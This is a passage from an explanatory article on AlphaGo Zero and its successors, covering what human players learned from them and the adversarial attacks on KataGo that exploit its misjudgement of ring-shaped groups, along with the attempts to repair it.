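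A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

Silver and colleagues gave each program five seconds per move and rated it on the Elo scale used for the AlphaGo ratings quoted earlier.

| Program | Use of human games | Hardware | Elo |
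|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting weights; fast policy | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Imitation policy; fast policy | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Imitation policy; fast policy | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | Not stated | 3,055 |

The last row is the network playing its most likely move without looking ahead. By the Elo formula, it would win about three games in eight against the full program that beat Fan Hui. Search adds more than 2,100 points, so after 40 days of training the network was still much weaker than the search it learned from.

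The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a more modern type, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. These gains came from the design alone, so a program that learned from human games could have had them too.

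### The same network with human teachers

In a cleaner test, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games for three days. The games came from the KGS server, which had also supplied the training examples for AlphaGo's imitation policy. They used the same loss, with the human move as the target, but cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth to keep the network from memorising who won each game. Both networks then played with the same search.

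The human-trained player was better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the results were:

| Network | First choice matched the professional's move | Squared error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days, larger | 51.3% | 0.180 |

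The paper's main text says that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but the paper's reported prediction errors show that the self-taught network was more accurate, even though it had never seen a human game. The comparison is a little unfair to the human-trained network, because its training put so little weight on game results.

Move prediction is the more useful comparison. It measures how often a network picks the professional's move, so a better move counts as an error, just as a blunder does. In the three-move position from earlier, a player who always chose the best move would match the human choice once in 10,000 games and would also win the most. The self-taught network matched professionals less often but won more, so at least some of its different moves must have been better, or it must have matched them in positions that mattered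 more.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Yet a network that learned only from its own games chose the same move as the professional about half the time, out of some 250 legal moves, and the stronger version agreed with professionals more often than the weaker one.

The experiment doesn't separate the quality of the examples from their quantity. The KGS games were played by amateurs, and each position has only one human move, while the search gives a probability for every move it considered. Self-play also produced far more data. At about 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games contain over 700 million positions, while AlphaGo trained on 30 million human positions. A larger collection of professional games might have narrowed the gap, but people can't keep producing new and better games on demand, as self-play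 does.

The match with AlphaGo Master is even less useful for isolating the effect of human games. Master used the same learning algorithm, search and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training from human games and kept the handcrafted features and simulated games of AlphaGo Lee. Any of these differences could explain why it lost. Training time probably doesn't, since *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the same approximate figure for both programs. The features are also an unlikely cause, because Wu found that removing similar ones from KataGo made it learn more slowly. That leaves the human starting point and the simulated games, and Silver and colleagues report no run that changed only one of them.

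Master started from human games and still beat the best professionals 60 times in a row, so learning from human examples does not limit a program to human-level play if it then learns from reward. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can also learn without human examples.

### What it rediscovered and what it learned late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played for immediate captures, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and the basics of keeping groups of stones alive. A game from hour 70 involved several battles at once, and White won by half a point.

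The relationship between AlphaGo Zero's play and human play is clearest in the corners, where professionals use set sequences called joseki that players have refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues traced five common joseki that the program found during its three-day run without ever having seen them. They also found that the corner sequence it played most often at 10 hours was a weak move. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, a stone placed on the third line from both edges of a corner, which professionals also play. The program later switched to a previously unknown variation of this invasion.

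Silver goes further in the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, saying that over the 40-day run the system found all the joseki that humans played and then began to discard some, such as one called the knight's move pincer. The published evidence covers only selected sequences, so "all" is hard to check. Even the smaller claim that it found many of them is striking, because it means that much of human opening theory is good enough that a program optimising only for winning arrived at it independently. The program rejected part of that theory only after finding something that worked better against itself.

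AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, which human beginners meet in their first lessons, only much later in training than Silver and colleagues expected. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it, and the same threat and extension repeat diagonally across the board. The outcome depends on whether the sequence reaches one of the defender's stones or the edge, perhaps 30 moves later. A person who knows the pattern can follow the diagonal by eye, but a search has to go through the moves one at a time, and a network has to learn that a stone in one corner can decide a fight in another.

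Facebook's researchers had the same trouble when they independently rebuilt AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, as an open-source program. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that their model learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, according to Facebook AI (2019). So a program can be far stronger than people overall and still be unreliable at something most amateurs can do. *ELF OpenGo* also found that the model's strength against other models varied a lot during training, while Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's progress as smooth.

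### Conditions that made it possible

Silver and colleagues list substantial knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero was given, although their paper describes it as learning "without human knowledge." The program knew the exact rules and used them to simulate the position after any sequence of moves, so its search always got the resulting position right. It also knew which moves were legal, that a rotated or mirrored board is an equivalent position, and how to score a finished game.

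Even in Go, human scoring rules don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories. During training, AlphaGo Zero instead used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position, so each game had a clear winner.

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of its own strength throughout training. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were good, and a player who always wins learns just as little. Two copies of the same program each win about half of their games, so the result depends on how they play. The program could also start from random play because its first opponents were random too, and learning to capture a few stones was enough to give it an advantage.

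The loop also needs an enormous amount of experience that can be generated quickly. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, the 4.9 million games of the first run took about nine years of search, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. Many practical tasks lack several of these conditions.

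### AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, used a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in December 2017. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use rotated and reflected board positions, because these are not equivalent in chess, and it accounted for draws. It also updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games. The settings were the same for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

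AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Against the chess program Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, and against the shogi program Elmo it won 90 of 100. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which judged positions using features that experts had designed and tuned over decades. As in Go, the program rediscovered human play, coming up with each of the twelve most popular human chess openings during its training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program can be both general and strong.

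MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, searches without a simulator of the game. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learns a substitute for all three. One part of its network turns the current position into a set of internal numbers, a second updates those numbers for an imagined move, and a third uses them to predict the policy and the value. Training requires the numbers only to lead to accurate predictions of the policy, the value and the reward, so they don't have to describe the board.

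In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero. The same method set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. It still needed a score and unlimited play of the real game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must do many things right before earning any points, it scored 0 from the standard starting positions, compared with a human tester's 4,753. A learned model can replace the rules, but the program has no basis for choosing one action over another until it has received some reward.

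Wu's KataGo put some knowledge of Go back in. It still starts from random play and uses no human games, but its network receives a few handcrafted inputs, including which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. It also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. Ownership shows the network which part of the board it misjudged, whereas a win or a loss is one piece of information for a whole game. Without the score and ownership predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, and without the handcrafted inputs and some minor Go-specific shortcuts it took about 1.55 times as long.

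Together with improvements that would apply to any game, these changes let KataGo become stronger than Facebook's program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation that program had used. KataGo's developers kept training it, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the total for the later networks at over 15,000 processor-days, compared with 513 for the first version. The paper describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

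## What people have learned from superhuman programs

People have had years to study the strong moves that AlphaGo Zero and its successors found without human help. Lee Sedol said after the 2016 match, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, was harsher after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

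People may be able to understand most machine strategies once they have seen them, in which case a move like Move 37 is puzzling only the first time. Players may instead copy what strong programs do without being able to explain why it works.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in each of these positions, and the researchers scored the player's move by this formula:

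quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

Both win rates are KataGo's estimates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% win rate and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

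The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Games also began to leave known sequences earlier, although the growing stock of old games makes that harder every year. The averages below come from the researchers' regression, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game. They are in percentage points, relative to a familiar move played before superhuman programs existed.

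| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals' novel moves improved more than their familiar ones, as Shin and colleagues emphasise, but are still slightly worse on average. The gap has shrunk from about 0.6 points to about 0.1.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points a move adds up to very roughly 18 points against an opponent who plays as professionals did before 2016. But KataGo's estimates assume very accurate play from then on. Wu thinks small gains in the opening matter much less between people, because the rest of a human game varies so much. Wu suspects that players benefited more from a program that could point out their mistakes quickly and consistently.

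A natural experiment helps separate the programs' effect on human play from other changes over the same period. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The timing of the improvement also fits. Choi and colleagues analysed nearly 750,000 moves, according to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. They found that move quality was stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017, then rose by more than half a point within a year and levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

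### Did the players just memorise?

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals were only repeating moves they had memorised from programs. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% showed a similar rise in quality. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also got better at replying just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have run out.

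The finding about novelty held up in similar tests. Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game than before. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated as if they had been played before AlphaGo. If players had been copying such games, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

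These tests are good evidence against rote copying of whole openings, but weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. A professional can memorise a corner sequence from a program and play it in a game whose full sequence of moves is new, and the novelty measure would count that game as original. A player who copies a program's second choice would also be counted as disagreeing with it. The results would look much the same if professionals had memorised many local patterns and learned when to use them, which is somewhere between copying and understanding.

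The professional Go player Shibano called a 2022 book *Fuseki Revolution* (*fuseki* is Japanese for the opening) and wrote that techniques invented by AI were replacing standard moves. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that players now study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played and that these have become the norm in top competition. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites a steep increase since 2017 in the agreement between human moves and the programs' moves, and raises the hypothesis that people are copying the machines' solutions and passing them on.

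Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looked for a revolution in opening play after AlphaGo in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found little evidence of one. Beheim mainly tracked the first two moves, which largely determine a game's opening family. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families appeared, unlike in the early 1930s, when Japanese players transformed the opening. Beheim concludes that modern programs, which learned without human games, have largely confirmed the main openings that people had already settled on.

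Two moves are a coarse measure, and most of the corner play that Shibano and Silver have in mind comes later. The findings are compatible if programs changed how professionals continue their openings more than which openings they choose.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People are more likely to understand a program's moves if the program represents the game in something like the terms they use themselves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero represents chess this way. The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. The researchers took positions from 100,000 games between people and computed the value of many human concepts in each position. These ranged from simple concepts, such as having both bishops, to broad ones, such as king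 safety and piece mobility, for which they used the scoring functions of the chess program Stockfish.

They then trained a linear probe for each concept, which is a weighted sum of the activations:

estimated concept = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations in one layer, and w and b are weights that the researchers fitted on some positions and tested on others. If the estimate is accurate, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. They repeated this for every layer at many points in training.

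Many chess concepts could be read more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw description of the board, so the network was computing them. Many of them appeared at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Its value estimate depended mostly on material (which pieces each side has) at first, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A second training run developed in a very similar way, although neither run followed the order in which human play developed historically.

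The probes could find only concepts that people had already defined, and their estimates were usually incomplete. They also measure correlation, so a concept may be readable from the network without affecting its moves. The study therefore supports the view that much of what AlphaZero learned overlaps with human chess knowledge, but it provides little information about the rest.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

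In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, so their five-step method could not start from a list of human terms.

1. Choose positions. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late.

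2. Find a concept. In each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it had judged clearly worse. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

   v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

   at each step along the lines, where z⁺ holds the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ those on a worse one. The list v is the concept, a direction in the network's activations along which the good plan scores higher. (If the plan consists of preventing something, the inequality is reversed.)

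3. Find more examples. Other positions in which the same v separates good lines from worse ones serve as exercises, which the researchers call prototypes.

4. Test whether the concept is teachable. For the student they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these exercises. They trained it on some of the exercises and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

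5. Test whether the concept is novel. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and checked how well the activations from each set could reconstruct v. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's positions always did better, which removed 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty test compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, not the ideas they can understand. A plan that people understand but rarely get to play could therefore count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that the individual elements of a concept they describe in detail were familiar, and say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combined them.

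Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
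|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

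The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Reasons for a move and words for a skill

One of the puzzles is good evidence that people can understand a surprising move after seeing it. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study,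 quotes the grandmaster, who correctly explained after seeing this line what the bishop move provokes and how White can exploit it.

The earlier version also describes a grandmaster who failed to apply one concept, giving up material in return for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle, but in the final round considered the right move and rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero's analysis shows to be harmless. The researchers suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero to things like getting the king to safety early. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final-round comments and then chose another.

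The grandmasters could give reasons for particular moves, but nobody has put into words what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The method produces no written description of a concept, and the grandmasters never received a label for one. The researchers summarize the concepts only vaguely and warn that any verbal description will sound like an existing idea, because words are tied to existing ideas. They taught the concepts through examples instead.

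This fits Wu's view that Move 37 was difficult because it required judging the resulting shapes, a skill that comes from practice and can't usefully be explained in words. If professionals would judge the move differently today, Wu expects the reason to be years of playing and reviewing games with programs, mostly without conscious reasoning. A fluent explanation of Move 37 might satisfy readers without helping them play such a move. Programs that comment on their moves in words, which Schut and colleagues trace to systems such as ChessGPT, therefore need to be tested in the same way as the grandmasters were, by checking whether people choose better moves in new positions after reading the comments.

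Players also do a lot of plain copying, especially weaker ones. In the online discussion in which Wu commented, an average amateur said that some corner sequences had disappeared from games at that level because players had been told they were bad, not because they could see why. But people copied like this before strong programs existed. Beheim gives the example of an opening move that was gaining popularity until the great player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996, after which it vanished from professional play.

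The evidence suggests that top players can understand many machine strategies once they have seen them, in the sense that they can follow the reasons for a move and sometimes find a similar one. But the grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles, and they saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples. The researchers may have discarded the concepts that people are least likely to understand.

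Understanding a program's moves has also not enabled people to play as well as it does, because they have to find such moves unaided throughout a game. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019 and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even becoming the best player would no longer mean being at the top, because there was an entity that nobody could beat. By 2026 professionals had studied with such programs for about nine years, but Shin Jinseo still started with a two-stone advantage against KataGo.

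## Go positions that superhuman programs misjudge

Shin Jinseo's two-stone start shows how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. In some positions, though, the strongest Go programs make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. The first sign of this was AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016.

### Move 78

Lee played White in the fourth game and took territory along the edges, while AlphaGo built up influence at the top and in the centre. Commentators had begun to think Lee was losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. The professional Gu Li had not foreseen it and called it a "divine move". Google put the odds of the move being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37.

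AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

AlphaGo's search also assigns prior probabilities to the opponent's moves, so it is slow to try an unlikely reply by Lee, just as it is with its own unlikely moves. In the earlier example, the search needed roughly 10,000 simulations before it first tried the move. For a reply by Lee, all of those simulations would have to pass through the position in which he could play it. If a tenth of AlphaGo's simulations reached that position, it would have needed about 100,000 in all.

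A single try also gives little information. AlphaGo began to compare the possible replies to a move only after trying it about 40 times. Until then, each try produced one value estimate and one fast simulated game, and the fast policy that played those games would seldom have found a precise follow-up. If nothing else favoured the move, 40 tries would take some 400,000 simulations through the position before it.

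This can explain how AlphaGo allowed move 78. It explains move 79 less well, because by then Lee's stone was on the board and every simulation started from that position. AlphaGo would also have had little earlier search to reuse, because it had hardly examined move 78. The rest of the error must come from AlphaGo's evaluation of the new position, or from later white moves that also had low priors. The Go writer David Ormerod suggested that the search had pruned the line that mattered. AlphaGo's search never deletes a move, but giving a move almost no simulations has much the same effect.

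Hassabis placed the mistake at move 79 and said that AlphaGo's value estimate stayed high until about move 87. This account does not explain why the estimate took about eight moves to fall. According to Fortune (2016), Hassabis also told reporters that the loss would help the team identify weaknesses.

AlphaGo made another serious mistake early in the fifth game, which it still won. Redmond guessed that it had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a long sequence that people learn as a pattern and that is hard to work out move by move. Wu has written that deep, sharp tactics are still the weakest part of strong programs' play. Professionals occasionally out-calculate the programs in such tactics, but Wu considers it unheard of for a person to beat them by better judgement over a whole game, the kind of judgement Move 37 depended on.

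### Training an opponent to find the mistakes

Lee found one good move in one game, but a program may also have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers looked for such weaknesses by training a second program that was rewarded only for beating KataGo.

The attacker started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies when it searches, but the attacker used KataGo's. The researchers could run that network on any position but gave the attacker no access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so they started it against an early version. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it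 to a stronger version and, later, to one that searched more.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. After training with 0.13% of the computation KataGo had used, it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The trick mostly stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

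They then trained another attacker against the protected KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won in a completely different way. These are its results against the ordinary KataGo, with the attacker always using 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
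| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. The attacker's training rewarded wins against KataGo, and it found a strategy that works on hardly any other opponent.

### The ring that KataGo misreads

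The attacker wins by getting KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a long chain that forms a ring. The attacker then surrounds that chain from outside. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties, and a player captures the chain by filling all of them. KataGo's network rates the chain as safe, and KataGo fails to rescue it before the attacker fills its liberties. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, when the game is already lost.

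Wu has proposed that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped chains because its network may count the same liberties more than once. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points of the board. To count the liberties of a long chain, such a network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. This works for a chain with ends, because the counts stop there, but in a ring a count can travel all the way round and the network can add the same liberties again. A chain with five liberties might then appear to have ten. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

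Wu tested the idea by editing positions to break the ring while leaving the rest of the fight as it was. The error disappeared, even though the chain still surrounded the attacker's stones. The researchers also compared the network's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Both findings suggest that the ring itself triggers the error, but neither confirms that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. Wu put the chance that the explanation is broadly right at over 70%.

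### Other programs and human players

The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an attacker that loses to amateurs should not beat superhuman programs at all. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, did much better after studying the attacker's games and learning to play the strategy without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by other people. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000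 simulations per move. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, RobertJasiek shared the news that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a strong program. Wu, KataGo's developer, wrote in the same thread that the weakness had first come to light in about 2020 or 2021. At the time, Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, as far as Wu remembered, MiniGo, and all of them misjudged rings in the same way. Wu therefore knew of the error before the attack, but nobody seems to have known that an opponent could bring about such a position in almost every game.

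### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu's project began playing 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo improved first in positions a few moves before the capture. Wu expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions only gradually, as each new network learned from games played by the one before.

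By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, using about half the computation of its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by exploiting ring-shaped groups of stones.

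Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, the first of which was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of this special training. Another retrained ring attacker beat the December 2023 network. They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. The sacrifice appears to rely on capturing a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a further ring attacker beat the May 2024 network.

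For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. At 256 simulations, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The next attacker then usually beat it with a ring of a slightly different size or shape that had different stones inside.

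Researchers also trained a fresh attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of its games, shows the attacker starting by getting KataGo to make bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These are normally strong, efficient shapes, but here the joined stones grow into a ring.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. If Wu's explanation were complete, a transformer should have much less trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top professionals. A retrained ring attacker beat it, and the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations.

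| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's training, May 2024 | Newer ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
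| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks less reliable than the original one, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 simulations, and increased the computation they needed. But the last attacker in the nine-round series still needed only 26% of the computation used to train its opponent, and the fresh attacker needed less than 5%.

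More recent papers still treat the problem as unresolved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists ladders and attacks on KataGo among the remaining imperfections of programs trained in this way. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to judge moves and warns that certain configurations of stones can systematically mislead such networks. Neither paper reports a new attack, so they don't show how large the weakness is now.

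KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026, after the tests in the table. AI Sensei reports that its analysis with these networks is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. The third defence is a reason not to assume that a transformer removes the ring problem, although the one Tseng and colleagues attacked was weaker and had learned from self-play without ring positions.

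### Why self-play leaves such gaps

Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of this ideal. Each copy tries to beat the other, but both use the same network and make the same errors, so self-play supplies an equal opponent but not an attacker.

If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy that owns the ring doesn't defend it, and the opposing copy doesn't attack it. Capturing a ring takes a plan of many moves, and every early move looks wasted. Random noise in the search makes the program try single odd moves, which is rarely enough to set up the whole plan. The games therefore seldom contain the capture that would correct the estimate. Wu guesses that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. If so, a faulty way of counting liberties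 would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, and training would do little to replace it.

The attacker had no such difficulty because it learned its own value estimates from games against KataGo, in which surrounding a ring led to wins.

Because a transformer failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause. They don't claim to have shown this, and they allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might not have the weakness. Their nine-round experiment also suggests that a shortage of examples is only part of the cause. Nearly a fifth of the networks' training games included ring attacks, and the networks learned to handle those attacks but failed on variants that are no harder for people to defend against. An amateur who understands why one ring is in danger can apply that understanding to other rings.

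If self-play is the cause, varied opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, or borrowing methods developed for poker and the board game Stratego that aim for play no opponent can exploit. They also think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks requires a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

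### Rarity and search

This arguably matters little in ordinary games of Go, because large rings rarely arise unless a player is trying to make one. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and tends to make the Go news. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won the 2026 match against KataGo 2–1 with the two-stone start. Shin had studied the program for months and still would not claim to beat it consistently on those terms.

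However, the rarity of these positions does not protect a program from an opponent who knows the weakness. Shin received two stones from KataGo and won two of three games, while Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. They played different versions, and Pelrine's opponent had probably not yet received the repaired network, but the contrast is far too large for ordinary differences in strength to explain.

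The other reply is that more search reduces the weakness, and the evidence for this is mixed. More search clearly helps against an attacker that has stopped training. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations instead of 512, and further training did little to restore it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers work, gives a similar result for the December 2023 network. The ring attacker's win rate against that network fell from 65% at 4,096 simulations to 27% at 65,536.

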